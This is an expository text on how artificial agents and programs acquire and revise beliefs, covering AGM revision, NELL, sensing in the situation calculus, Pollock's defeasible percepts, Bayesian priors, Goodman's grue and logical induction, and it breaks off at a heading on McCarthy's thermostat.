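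The postulates also fail for beliefs about one's own ignorance. Suppose a base believes "I don't know whether it is raining". Nothing it believes implies that it is not raining, so if a user reports rain, postulate 4 requires it to add the report and keep everything else. It would then believe both that it is raining and that it doesn't know whether it is. Smullyan would call such a reasoner peculiar. It is therefore best to apply AGM only to sentences about the outside world and have the base recompute its beliefs about itself after each change.

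A contradiction does not always mean that one of the facts an agent started with is false. *Reasoning about Incomplete Agents* (Chalupsky and Shapiro, 1996) describes an artificial agent called Cassie, who teaches complexity theory. She believes that her student Oscar knows certain premises. She reasons from them as if they were her own, reaches a conclusion, and infers that Oscar believes it too. His exam shows that he doesn't. Cassie now has contradictory beliefs about Oscar, and without special treatment she could derive any sentence from them. But her premises about him may all be true, since he may have failed to draw the conclusion. Chalupsky and Shapiro therefore let Cassie treat such predictions as defaults, which she drops if they conflict with beliefs that don't rest on any prediction.

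### NELL

In all these examples a person supplies the facts. In January 2010 Tom Mitchell's group at Carnegie Mellon University started NELL (the Never-Ending Language Learner), a program meant to fill its own knowledge base by reading the web. Andrew Carlson, Justin Betteridge, Bryan Kisiel and colleagues described its first months in *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning* (2010).

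The designers gave NELL 123 categories, such as cities and companies, and 55 relations, such as which team plays which sport. They added ten to fifteen examples of each and 500 million web pages. They also gave it non-logical axioms specifying which categories exclude one another and what kinds of things each relation can connect.

Four components proposed new facts, called candidates. One used the phrases around names as evidence. If many known cities appeared after "mayor of", other names in that position were probably cities too. Another extracted items from lists and tables on web pages, a third classified noun phrases by features such as their endings, and a fourth learned rules that inferred new relations from known ones.

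A separate component decided which candidates to promote to beliefs. It accepted a candidate if one source proposed it with a probability above 0.9, or if several sources proposed it with less confidence. It rejected a candidate that would put something into two mutually exclusive categories. That version of NELL never demoted a belief, so in a conflict it kept the older belief, whereas Kaplan and Schubert's machine keeps the newer one.

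After 67 days NELL had added 242,453 beliefs. Human judges checked a sample, and Carlson and colleagues estimated that 74 per cent of the beliefs were true, which would make some 63,000 false. Precision fell during the run, from about 90 per cent for beliefs added in the first third to 71 per cent in the second and 57 per cent in the last. This was partly because NELL learned new phrases from its existing beliefs, so an early mistake could produce further ones.

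Steve Lohr reported an example in the *New York Times* in October 2010. NELL had correctly classified many pies, breads and cakes as baked goods, but then added "Internet cookies". Because it had read "I deleted my Internet cookies", it inferred from "I deleted my files" that files were probably baked goods too. The exclusions between categories should have prevented this, but NELL apparently had no belief about cookies or the internet that conflicted with the mistake. Mitchell corrected the entry by hand and restarted NELL's learning about baked goods.

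## A robot that forms beliefs from its sensors

Unlike NELL, which read sentences people had written, a robot with a door sensor receives only a signal, such as a 1 or a 0. Its program must turn the signal into a sentence like "the door is open" before it can reason about the door. A designer can store a sentence that connects sensor readings with the state of the door, or write a rule that derives the belief directly from the signal.

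### Sensing actions

Designers who store the connecting sentence often use the situation calculus, a logical language for describing how actions change the world. S₀ is the initial situation, and do(*a*, *s*) is the situation that results from performing action *a* in situation *s*. Sardiña, De Giacomo and colleagues, in *On Ability to Autonomously Execute Agent Programs with Sensing*, give an example of an axiom for a sensing action:

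SF(senseDoor(*d*), *s*) ≡ Open(*d*, *s*)

The left side is true if the action senseDoor(*d*), performed in situation *s*, returns the reading 1. The right side is true if door *d* is open in *s*. So the reading is 1 if the door is open and 0 if it is not. The lecture slides *Belief Change in the Situation Calculus* (2004) credit Levesque with introducing SF in 1996.

The program records each action the robot performs and the reading it returned. Suppose the robot starts by sensing the door and gets a 1. It can then reason:

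1. Sensing the door in S₀ returns 1 if and only if the door is open in S₀. (Sensing axiom.)
2. Sensing the door in S₀ returned 1. (From the record.)
3. The door is open in S₀. (From 1 and 2.)
4. Sensing a door does not open or close it. (Another axiom.)
5. The door is still open after the robot has sensed it. (From 3 and 4.)

A reading of 0 would have put the negation of line 2 into the record, and the robot would have concluded that the door was closed. Line 2 has the same effect as a TELL, but no user has to type it. Lines 1 and 4 are non-logical axioms, which the robot had before it looked at any door.

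Scherl and Levesque (2003), in *Knowledge, action, and the frame problem*, treat sensing as a change in which situations the agent considers possible. After the robot senses the door, a situation is possible for it if and only if two conditions hold:

- The situation results from sensing the door in a situation that was possible for the robot before.
- In that earlier situation, the door was open if it is actually open, and closed if it is actually closed.

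Suppose the robot doesn't know whether the door is open or whether the light is on, which leaves four possible situations. If the door is open, sensing it rules out the two situations in which the door is closed. The robot now believes that the door is open but still has no belief about whether the light is on.

An ordinary action can change the robot's beliefs without a sensor reading that rules out a situation. If the robot presses the light switch and its theory includes the axiom that pressing the switch turns the light on, the robot replaces each of the two situations with one where the light is on. It now believes that the light is on, based on the axiom and a record of its own action.

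Under Scherl and Levesque's second condition, the sensor is never wrong, because what the robot comes to believe depends directly on the actual state of the door. With a recorded reading, a fault can produce a 1 when the door is closed, and the robot then derives that the door is open. If it had already derived that the door was closed, its theory becomes inconsistent. Later work in the same framework ranks situations by plausibility and takes the agent to believe whatever is true in the most plausible ones. A robot that wrongly believed the door was closed can then change its mind after a reading of 1, because it had kept some less plausible situations where the door was open. This corrects the robot's earlier belief, but to handle a faulty sensor, the designer must also change the sensing axiom.

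A robot that plans ahead must also consider readings it hasn't yet received. In an example that Sardiña and colleagues discuss, an agent wants to cut down a tree. It can chop, and it can look to see whether the tree is down. Its theory implies that some finite number of chops will be enough, but sets no upper limit. A program that alternates chopping and looking until the tree is down is therefore certain to succeed. But under one natural definition of knowing how to carry out a program, the agent doesn't know how to carry out this one. This definition requires checking separately at each step which readings are consistent with the theory, and "not down yet" is consistent after any number of chops. Only an endless series of such readings contradicts the theory. Sardiña and colleagues therefore consider each possible environment separately, together with all the readings it would produce,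 and require the program to finish in every one.

The example also shows that sensor readings cannot overturn some stored axioms. If the tree is still standing after a million chops, the agent will still believe that it is going to fall, because no finite number of readings is inconsistent with its theory.

### Percepts as defeasible reasons

In *Perceiving and Reasoning about a Changing World*, the philosopher John Pollock allows for misleading appearances from the start. He implemented his account in OSCAR, a software architecture for rational agents. Perception begins when something stimulates the sensors and ends with beliefs, and Pollock calls the last state before the beliefs a percept. His basic rule is that if an agent has a percept with the content P at time *t*, it has a defeasible reason to believe that P is true at *t*.

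A defeasible reason supports its conclusion, but further information can cancel that support. The word comes from the philosophy of law, where H. L. A. Hart introduced it in 1948, according to Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning*. Roderick Chisholm then applied the idea to perception. He argued that someone who seems to see something red may presume that something red is there, unless he learns, for example, that all the light around him is red, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*.

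Pollock distinguishes two ways to defeat such a reason. Suppose the robot concludes that a box is red because the box looks red to it.

- A *rebutting defeater* is a reason to believe that the conclusion is false. If the person who painted the box says that it is white, the robot has a reason to believe that it is not red.
- An *undercutting defeater* attacks the connection between the reason and the conclusion. If the robot learns that red lamps are shining on the box, it should stop relying on the box's appearance. But white and red boxes both look red under these lamps, so it has no reason to believe that the box is not red.

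The difference affects what the robot should believe next. The painter's word conflicts with the box's appearance, so the robot must compare the strengths of the two reasons. Learning about the lamps leaves the robot with no opinion about the colour unless it has other evidence. If it then learns that someone had switched the lamps off before it looked, the undercutting defeater fails and the robot can go back to believing that the box is red.

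Pollock's rule includes the time, which prevents a false conflict. If the door looks open at noon and closed at one, a rule without times would give the robot reasons to believe both that the door is open and that it is closed. With times, the robot can consistently believe that the door was open at noon and closed at one.

OSCAR also gives each reason a strength from 0 to 1. A strength of *r* corresponds to a probability of (*r* + 1)/2, so if the rule for percepts has a strength of 0.9, the robot treats its senses as 95 per cent reliable in normal conditions. Suppose it learns that only 60 per cent of the things that look red under these lamps are red. This defeats the original reason. Pollock doesn't want the robot to ignore the percept completely, so a supplementary rule gives it a weaker reason, of strength 2 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 0.2. At 50 per cent or less, the percept would provide no reason.

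Only some descriptions of a perceiver's circumstances should count as reasons to distrust his senses. Pollock imagines someone born in the first second of the twentieth century, which has no bearing on how well he sees colours. This person belongs to the class of people who either were born in that second or are wearing rose-coloured glasses. Things that look red to members of this class are often not red, because nearly all of them are wearing the glasses, but he should still trust his eyes. Pollock therefore requires the circumstances to be "projectible", a term philosophers use for properties that support generalisations. He admits that nobody has an acceptable theory of which properties these are, so anyone who builds a robot on his principles must decide without one.

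### A cave with pits

A robot can use its percepts to form beliefs about places it has never sensed. Wumpus World, a standard test problem in artificial intelligence, is a cave divided into squares. Some squares contain pits, one contains a monster called the Wumpus, and every square that shares a side with a pit has a breeze. This example uses a cave of nine squares and leaves out the Wumpus. The robot starts at (0,0), where the first number gives the column and the second the row. It visits (1,0) and (0,1) and finds a breeze only at (1,0).

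| | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 2 | no pit | unknown | unknown |
| Row 1 | visited, no breeze | no pit | unknown |
| Row 0 | visited, no breeze | visited, breeze | pit |

The robot can fill in the unvisited squares as follows:

1. There is a breeze at (1,0), so there is a pit at (0,0), (1,1) or (2,0).
2. The robot has stood on (0,0) without falling, so there is no pit there.
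3. There is no breeze at (0,1), so there is no pit at (1,1) or (0,2).
4. The pit must be at (2,0).

Before it uses the breezes, the robot knows that the three visited squares are safe, which leaves 2⁶ = 64 arrangements of pits in the other six. The percepts and the rule about breezes together exclude all but eight. If the robot later learns that a fan was blowing at (1,0), it no longer has a reason to believe in the breeze, and it should also give up its belief in the pit at (2,0). It can still believe that (1,1) is safe, since that belief depended on a different percept.

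Sometimes a robot's percepts fit more than one possibility. In one cave in *Almost Ideal*, a dissertation by Dantas (2016), a reasoner built on Pollock's theory believes only that the Wumpus is at (1,2) or (2,1), while a Bayesian reasoner gives each square a credence of 0.495. Dantas ran both in simulated caves of sizes 2 to 10, with 1,000 trials for each size. Both reasoners' scores levelled off at about two thirds of the maximum. The Bayesian reasoner's computing time grew exponentially with the size of the cave, while that of Pollock's method grew only polynomially.

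### The link between the reading and the door

"If the sensor reads 1, the door is open" is contingent. It is false if a broken wire or tape over the sensor makes it read 1 while the door is closed. A robot that derives "the door is open" from "the sensor reads 1" therefore needs more than logic and the reading. It can store the conditional as a premise and apply modus ponens, or it can use a rule that lets it infer "the door is open" directly from "the sensor reads 1".

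Rudolf Carnap discussed rules of this type in *The Logical Syntax Of Language*, first published in German in 1934. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* points out that what Carnap calls a language is really a theory, because it includes axioms and rules of inference. He divides its rules into logical rules (L-rules) and physical rules (P-rules). If the language defines iron as a metal, one can infer "it is of metal" from "this body is of iron" by L-rules alone. Inferring "it cannot float on water" also requires P-rules, which in this example are physical laws.

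Carnap tests whether an inference is logical by replacing any defined non-logical words with their definitions, then uniformly replacing the remaining non-logical words with others of the same type. The inference is logical if it remains correct under every such replacement. The inference from "the sensor reads 1" to "the door is open" fails this test, because a language can have a rule that allows it without having a rule that allows the inference from "the sensor reads 1" to "the window is open".

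He thought that P-rules could include specific observations as well as general laws. One could even make every sentence that science currently accepts valid in the language, though one would then have to keep changing the language. He considered whether to include P-rules, and how many, "a matter of convention" and at most a question of what is expedient.

A robot with a P-rule about its sensor can therefore have a contingent commitment that isn't in its list of sentences. If it can also reason by supposition, it can make the commitment explicit. It supposes that the sensor reads 1, infers that the door is open, and concludes "if the sensor reads 1, the door is open". It has then derived a contingent sentence from no premises. The proof that a machine without premises can derive only tautologies applies only when the machine's rules are sound, and the sensor rule is not, because it can lead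 from a truth to a falsehood.

Carnap argued that once a language has P-rules, one can recognise the truth or falsity of some contingent sentences from their form, as one can with tautologies. Wittgenstein had written that nobody can recognise from a non-logical sentence alone whether it is true, and Carnap replied that this overlooks the conventional part of constructing a language. But from a sentence's form one can recognise only that the rules make it valid. If the designer gave the robot a mistaken rule about its sensor, the sentence will be valid in the robot's language but false.

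The choice of design makes a practical difference to the robot, though convention may settle which one a logician prefers. A robot that stores the conditional "if the sensor reads 1, the door is open" can also use it backwards, and infer from "the door is closed" that the sensor does not read 1. A robot with only the one-way rule can't do this unless it can reason by supposition. A stored conditional is also easier to correct. If a user reports that the sensor is broken, AGM contraction can remove the conditional. But contraction can't remove a rule that the designer has built into the consequence relation, so the robot will treat a fact about its wiring as a logical truth, like "it is raining or it is not raining".

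Pollock's rule for percepts avoids this because it is defeasible. Unlike Carnap's P-rules, it starts from a percept instead of a sentence the robot already believes. OSCAR stores percepts, desires and conclusions as formulas and labels each by type, because it should not draw the same inferences from wanting a box to be red as from seeing that it is red.

Storing the conditional doesn't eliminate such rules altogether. The robot still needs the premise "the sensor reads 1", and some part of the program must add this sentence when the voltage on the wire is high. That step can also go wrong if the wire picks up interference. A designer could add a sentence about voltages, but the program would then need a way to form a belief about the voltage from the wire.

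An engineer can describe the commitment as a belief even when the robot does not store it. If the robot keeps driving into a closed door, the engineer may say it wrongly believes that a reading of 1 means the door is open, whether the mistake is in a stored sentence or in a rule. According to *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the beliefs we ascribe to a program are likely to resemble the structure its designer had in mind.

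### Causing a belief and justifying it

The sensor's signal causes the robot to believe that the door is open. Philosophers disagree about whether a sensory state can also justify a belief, which would require the state to be a reason to think the belief is true.

Donald Davidson argued in "A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge" (1983) that only a belief can be a reason for another belief, and that sensations merely cause beliefs. On this view, a signal from a robot's door sensor could not be the robot's reason to believe that the door is open. The robot would have a reason only if it had other beliefs that supported this one, for example that the sensor is working.

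Pollock considers the objection that reasoning, by definition, leads from beliefs to beliefs, so percepts can't be part of it. He calls this "just a verbal quibble". People can ask whether the way something looks supports what they concluded about it, much as they assess an inference. He sees no reason why a designer couldn't give a robot beliefs about its percepts and start all its reasoning from those, but he thinks this would usually waste computation. His reply works against an objection that rests only on the definition of "reasoning". Davidson also had a substantive worry that a sensation can't be true or false, and so can't support the truth of anything else.

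Pollock's percepts have contents that can be true, but he gives a percept the same content as the belief it is a reason for, so the content depends on the rule. Suppose a designer connects the wires the wrong way round, so that the robot concludes "the door is open" whenever the door is closed. By Pollock's definition, the percept it has in front of a closed door has the content "the door is open", which fits the rule. So the match between percept and belief can't show that the designer chose the right rule. To show that, one needs to know how often the door is open when the robot has the percept. Pollock partly allows for this by saying that the strength of the rule should roughly match how reliable the agent's perception normally is.

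John McDowell thought that Davidson's view left beliefs without any rational control by the world. In *Mind and World* (1994) he agreed that a mere cause can at most excuse a belief, as a blow to the head might excuse a confused one, but he denied that experience is a mere cause. When someone sees that a door is open, the experience already involves the concepts of a door and of being open, so the experience itself can be a reason for the belief. This doesn't help a simple robot much, because McDowell ties such experience to a capacity to reflect on one's concepts and reasons, which a program that copies a bit from a wire into a list doesn't have.

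Wilfrid Sellars proposed a different requirement in "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind" (1956). He accepted that people make observation reports without inferring them, but held that a report expresses knowledge only if it reliably indicates the fact it describes and the speaker knows that it does. In his example, John sells ties in a shop that has just installed electric lighting. He says that a tie is green, then sees in daylight that it is blue. He learns to say that ties "look" green under the lamps, but he can do so only because he already knows what it is for a tie to be green and in what light one can tell. By this standard, the robot with the red lamps needs some knowledge about lamps as well as percepts.

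The dispute matters for a machine because its designer chose the link. Suppose one designer tests a door sensor a thousand times before writing the rule, and another guesses that 1 means "open" and happens to be right. Their robots have the same program and equally reliable sensors, so they form the same beliefs. If reliability is enough for justification, both robots' beliefs are equally well justified. If the robot itself must have grounds for trusting its sensor, neither robot has them, because only the first designer has the test results. Dantas agrees with traditional epistemologists that describing how people form beliefs doesn't show which beliefs are justified. Likewise, a robot's wiring diagram doesn't show which of its beliefs are justified.

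The first designer could copy the test results into the robot's memory. The robot could then cite them in support of its belief, though it would be relying on the designer's testimony. The robot could also test the sensor for itself by comparing the readings with what its camera shows. If the two agreed a thousand times, that would be good evidence that both worked, unless they shared a fault. But the robot would need a rule for interpreting the camera, and a reason to expect the next reading to be like the first thousand.

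## A learning program that starts from a prior probability

A robot whose door sensor has agreed with its camera a thousand times cannot deduce that they will agree next time. It must infer this by induction, which goes beyond what its premises guarantee. The philosopher Charles Peirce called such inferences "ampliative", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*.

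One way to build a program that makes such inferences is to give it credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1. Its prior is the set of credences it has before it receives any data.

### Credences and conditionalisation

Bayesian epistemology, the theory of credences, is named after Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century clergyman. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, its two main formal elements are the laws of probability, which limit the credences an agent may hold together, and conditionalisation, a rule for how those credences change.

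A program with a finite number of possible worlds divides a total credence of 1 among them, and its credence in a sentence is the total credence of the worlds where the sentence is true. A logical truth is true at every world, so it gets credence 1. A contingent sentence is true at some worlds and false at others, so its credence is strictly between 0 and 1 if every world has some credence. When the program learns E, it sets the credence of the worlds where E is false to 0 and scales up the rest in proportion until they add up to 1. Its new credence in A is therefore its old credence in "A and E" divided by its old credence in E.

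| World | Prior | After learning that it is cold |
|---|---|---|
| raining and cold | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| raining and not cold | 0.1 | 0 |
| cold and not raining | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| neither | 0.4 | 0 |

Learning that it is cold raises this program's credence in rain from 0.4 to 0.6, although cold weather implies neither rain nor its absence. A knowledge base would remove the same two worlds but still answer no to both "Is it raining?" and "Is it not raining?".

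The program also had a credence of 0.4 in rain before it received any data, whereas an empty knowledge base contains nothing about the weather. A Bayesian program can't start empty, because it must divide its credence among the worlds somehow. If it starts with a credence of 0 in a world, that credence will stay at 0 whatever the program observes, because scaling up 0 gives 0.

### Three tosses of a coin

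Rudolf Carnap spent much of his later career studying which prior a reasoner should have. He contrasted two priors that can be illustrated with three tosses of a coin, which have eight possible sequences of heads and tails. One program gives all eight sequences the same credence. Another gives the same credence to each possible number of heads (none, one, two or three) and divides it equally among the sequences with that number. A third program, added here for comparison, starts with a low credence in long runs.

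| | Equal sequences | Equal counts | Against runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHH | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/20 |
| HHT, HTH, THH | 1/8 each | 1/12 each | 3/20 each |
| HTT, THT, TTH | 1/8 each | 1/12 each | 3/20 each |
| TTT | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/20 |
| Credence in a third head after two heads | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/4 |

Suppose the first two tosses are heads. Each program eliminates six sequences and keeps HHH and HHT. The equal-counts program gave these prior probabilities of 1/4 and 1/12, a ratio of three to one, so its credence in a third head is now 3/4. The equal-sequences program gave them equal prior probabilities, so its credence in a third head is still 1/2, and it has learned nothing about the third toss from the first two.

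More data would not help the equal-sequences program. After *h* heads in *n* tosses, the equal-counts program's credence that the next toss will be heads is (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Suppose "heads" means that the robot's sensor and camera agree. After a thousand agreements in a row, the equal-counts program has a credence of 1001/1002 in another one, while the equal-sequences program still has a credence of 1/2.

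All three programs obey the laws of probability, accept the same logical truths and conditionalise on the same data. The data and logic rule out every sequence except HHH and HHT, so the probability each program gives to heads on the last toss depends only on how its prior weighted these two sequences.

### Where a prior could come from

Carnap hoped that logic would supply the answer. He distinguished statistical probability, which describes a physical feature of an object such as a die, from inductive probability, which relates a hypothesis to evidence. He held that a correct statement of inductive probability, such as "given two heads, the probability of a third is 3/4", is true by logic alone, even though "the third toss will be heads" is contingent. A program could then derive all its probabilities about the coin from logic and data.

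Carnap at first preferred the equal-counts prior, because a reasoner with the equal-sequences prior can't learn from experience. In 1952 he described a continuum of methods. After *h* heads in *n* tosses of the coin, they give the next head a credence of (*h* + λ/2)/(*n* + λ), where λ is a number the user chooses. With λ = 2 this is the equal-counts rule. As λ grows, the credence approaches 1/2 whatever the data, and with λ = 0 a program that has seen two heads in two tosses is certain of a third. The value that predicts best depends on how regular the tosses are, which is a contingent matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes Carnap as an objective Bayesian but adds that he perhaps became more subjective in his later work.

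Nelson Goodman raised a different problem in the 1940s and 1950s. His best-known example uses the invented word "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain time if they are green and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, but the two words lead to different predictions about emeralds first examined after that time.

The coin shows how this affects a prior. We can call a toss "hails" if it is one of the first two and lands heads, or if it is the third and lands tails. If a program applies the equal-counts rule to hails, it gives the same credence to each possible number of hails. After two heads, which are also two hails, its credence that the third toss will be hails is 3/4. Hails on the third toss means tails, so its credence in a third head is 1/4.

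Whether "hails" or "heads" seems artificial depends on which words we start with. We mention the position of the toss to define "hails", but someone who had grown up with "hails" and its opposite would have to mention it to define "heads". Carnap replied to Goodman that the basic words of the language should stand for purely qualitative properties. This may be good advice, but logic alone doesn't determine which words meet this requirement, because "heads" and "hails" are both non-logical words and the rules of logic treat them alike. Pollock needed the same distinction when he required a perceiver's circumstances to be "projectible", Goodman's term.

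In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior based on computer programs. Each hypothesis is a program that prints a sequence of observations, and a program *k* bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ᵏ, so shorter programs count for more. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) lists the advantages of the resulting predictor: it gives some credence to every computable sequence, favours simple hypotheses, and predicts as well as any computable predictor apart from a constant amount of error. However, no computer can calculate its credences exactly.

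The length of a program also depends on the machine that runs it. Suppose that on one machine the shortest program for "always heads" is 10 bits long and the shortest for "two heads, then always tails" is 15. If these were the only hypotheses, then after two heads the predictor's credence that the next toss will be heads would be 32/33. On a machine where the lengths are swapped, it would be 1/33.

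As Garrabrant and colleagues note, changing the machine changes the results only by a constant factor. This is because each machine can run the other's programs using a translator of fixed length. In the long run the data outweigh this factor, but a 100-bit translator can change a weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, which three tosses will not overcome. The choice of machine therefore raises Goodman's problem again, though the harm a bad choice can do is limited.

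### Whether a prior is a belief

A prior isn't a sentence, so it can't be true or false, and a single toss can't refute a credence of 3/4. The part of the prior that responds to data is only a disposition to form beliefs, like the robot's rule for interpreting its sensor. For example, the equal-counts program is disposed to expect a third head if it sees two.

However, the same prior includes opinions that don't depend on any data. Before the first toss, the equal-counts program has a credence of 1/2 that all three tosses will come out alike, while the equal-sequences program has 1/4. They disagree about something contingent and would accept different bets on it.

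Whether a program believes something outright depends on how much credence belief requires. If 0.8 is enough, the equal-sequences program starts out believing that the tosses will not all be heads, since its credence in this is 7/8. It also believes, for each of the other seven sequences, that the sequence will not occur, though it is certain that one of the eight will. These beliefs are jointly inconsistent. Unlike Smullyan's reasoner, a program that believes whatever it finds probable enough lacks logical closure, meaning that it doesn't believe everything that follows from its beliefs. Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox is the same problem with lottery tickets in place of sequences.

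A prior thus contains some contingent opinions and many dispositions to form others. A program does not have to store the opinions. It could keep a table of eight credences, or calculate (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2) whenever someone asks about the next toss. Both designs would lead to the same bets on that toss.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares Carnap's probability measures with David Lewis's "initial" credences, which an agent has before it has learned anything. It is hard to say what a newborn child's credences would be, but a designer can look up a program's prior in its code.

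Some philosophers, called evidentialists, want beliefs to reflect only the evidence, but a Bayesian agent's beliefs also reflect its prior, according to an abstract on PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers. One response is to give the agent a set of priors and let it hold only the opinions they all share. Roger White and Aron Vallinder have objected that such an agent may never learn. Suppose its set contains every prior that gives some credence to each of the eight sequences. Before the first toss, its credences in heads on the third toss cover everything between 0 and 1. After two heads they still do, because the set contains a prior for every ratio between the credences in HHH and HHT. The agent can avoid this only by leaving out some of the priors, and then it needs a reason for its choice.

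### Uncertainty about logic

A Bayesian agent is certain of every logical truth from the start, so it only has to learn contingent facts, such as how a coin landed. Real programs lack this logical omniscience. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a computer whose program we know but whose output we don't. The output may depend on a coin toss that we didn't see, in which case we can't work it out by thinking. Or the program may calculate whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, which we could work out but haven't.

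An agent that follows the laws of probability cannot be uncertain about the digit. Suppose the digit is a 7. Then, given the axioms of arithmetic, "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is a 7. If A implies B, the agent must give B at least as much credence as A, so it must be as sure that the digit is a 7 as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. The statistician I. J. Good had recognised this problem by 1950.

The usual defence of the probability laws requires the same thing. If an agent's credences break the laws, a bookmaker can offer it a "Dutch book", a set of bets that each look fair to the agent but together guarantee a loss. Ellery Eells pointed out in 1990 that, to do this, the bookmaker needs to know only one logical fact that the agent doesn't.

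In 1967 Ian Hacking proposed a weaker requirement, under which an agent need only be certain of the logical truths it knows to be logical truths. It may give credence to impossible situations until it discovers that they are impossible. Someone filling in a truth table can then become more confident of a tautology with each row. Haim Gaifman's 2004 version restricts the agent to a small stock of sentences and requires its credences to respect only the logical relations it can establish with its limited resources.

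These proposals permit uncertainty about logic, but Garrabrant and colleagues object that this kind of relaxation leaves open which credences to assign before there is a proof. Before anyone has calculated the digit, a credence of 0.1 that it is a 7 seems sensible and 0.95 does not, yet Hacking's requirement allows both.

### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues treat a program's credences as prices in a market. Each day the program publishes a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Meanwhile, a theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proved sentences. Traders, which are also programs, buy and sell shares based on the prices, and the market must accept their orders.

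Suppose the market keeps the price of "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share every day. Once the theorem prover proves the sentence, the trader makes 50 cents a day, and it never risks more than it paid before the proof.

The theorem prover may never settle some sentences, so the definition needs a way to value shares in them. Each day, it uses every assignment of true and false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes all the sentences proved so far true. Each assignment gives a value for the trader's holdings. The trader *exploits* the market if these values, over all days and all such assignments, never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit. A market meets the *logical induction criterion*, and is called a *logical inductor*, if no trader whose strategy for day *n* can be computed in time polynomial in *n* exploits it.

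A trader can make money on sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose a share in "Peano Arithmetic is consistent" costs 20 cents and a share in "Peano Arithmetic is inconsistent" costs 30 cents. Ten shares of each cost $5 in total and are worth $10 whichever sentence is true. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) contrasts this with a market that pays out only when a sentence has a proof. Prices in such a market would measure provability. If Peano Arithmetic proves neither sentence, shares in both would be worthless, and the two credences would not add up to 1.

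A sentence that refers to its own price could leave the market with no stable price. An example is "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". Traders should buy it below 50 cents, because it is then true, and sell it at 50 cents or more, because it is then false. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring that a trader's orders change continuously with the price. A trader that buys at one price and sells at another must then do neither at some price in between.

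Their algorithm for setting prices works as follows:

1. It lists all the efficient traders. On day *n* it combines the first *n* of them into one large trader, with budgets that limit their losses and smaller weights for traders further down the list.
2. It looks for prices at which the large trader can gain at most a tiny amount, whichever sentences turn out to be true. Continuity guarantees that such prices exist.
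3. It publishes these prices and repeats the process the next day with one more trader.

If any trader on the list could exploit the market, so could the large one. It cannot, because its total gains remain bounded.

### Guarantees in the limit

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every logical inductor's credence in each sentence converges to a limit. If a credence, treated as a price, kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. In the limit, the credences obey the laws of probability. Sentences that the prover's theory proves get credence 1, sentences that it refutes get 0, and sentences that it can neither prove nor refute get a credence strictly between 0 and 1.

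These results alone would not be very impressive, because a program could meet the first two requirements by giving every sentence credence 0 until the theorem prover had proved it. Logical inductors also learn patterns before the proofs arrive. Suppose a slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 for every input, but the theory can't prove this in general. For each particular *n*, the theory can prove "the output for input *n* is 0, 1 or 2" by running the program, which may take millions of days. The sentences are easy to write down, so a trader could buy them whenever the inductor's credence in them was low and wait for the proofs. The inductor's credence in the *n*th sentence on day *n* therefore approaches 1, however long the proof takes. Similarly, if no efficient trader can predict the digits of π better than chance, the inductor learns to give a credence of about 0.1 to the claim that a distant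 digit is a 7.

A logical inductor can also learn about contingent matters. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter version of the work, describes logical inductors as performing "universal empirical induction given enough time to think". If the language contains symbols that the theory implies nothing about, the inductor's limiting credences about them are at least as high as those of Solomonoff's predictor, up to a constant factor. The symbols could stand for the pixels of a webcam image, and the theorem prover could be a process that reports each pixel.

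In 1964 Gaifman proposed that a reasoner's credence in a general claim should approach 1 as it checks more and more of the instances. This property is desirable, but no computable method can both have it and be coherent in the limit. For example, the consistency of PA is the general claim that no number codes a derivation of a contradiction. If PA is consistent, it can prove each instance of this claim but not the claim itself. A logical inductor for PA therefore becomes nearly certain of each instance, while its limiting credence in PA's consistency remains below 1.

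### Credences on a particular day

The criterion places no condition on any one day's credences. If someone set all of a logical inductor's prices on day 23 to 0, including the price of "1 + 1 = 2", it would still be a logical inductor, because a trader could make a large profit that day but not an unlimited one. The same is true of changes on any finite number of days.

Early credences can also break the laws of probability. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of an inductor that on day 17 has a credence of 0.12 in a conjunction and only 0.01 in one of its parts. Dividing the first by the second, as conditionalisation does, would give a credence of 12, so their definition of conditional credence limits the result to 1.

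A user also cannot calculate how long to wait. Suppose a program could calculate, for every sentence and every margin, a deadline after which the credence must be within that margin of 1 if the sentence is provable. It could then decide whether any sentence is provable by running two searches at once, one for a proof and the other for a margin and a day after its deadline on which the credence is still too low. If the sentence is provable, the first search succeeds. If it is not, its limiting credence is below 1, so the second does. But no program can decide provability in a theory such as PA, so no program can calculate the deadlines.

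Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical". It uses its resources inefficiently, and nobody can direct it to a particular question, such as Goldbach's conjecture. The theory offers no guarantee to a designer who needs a credence in that conjecture by a set date.

The algorithm also has something like a prior, because its designer must choose the order in which to list the traders. Two designers who chose different orders could get different credences for a conjecture at any stage before its proof. For a sentence that the theory cannot settle, such as "PA is consistent", the difference could be permanent.

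MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. He used probability theory and the theory of algorithms to model fair bets on unproven mathematical statements, and related the model to Doron Zeilberger's idea of "semi-rigorous proofs", which establish a result only with high probability. MacFie concluded that such proofs would be inherently subjective.

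## McCarthy's thermostat and the ascription of belief to machines

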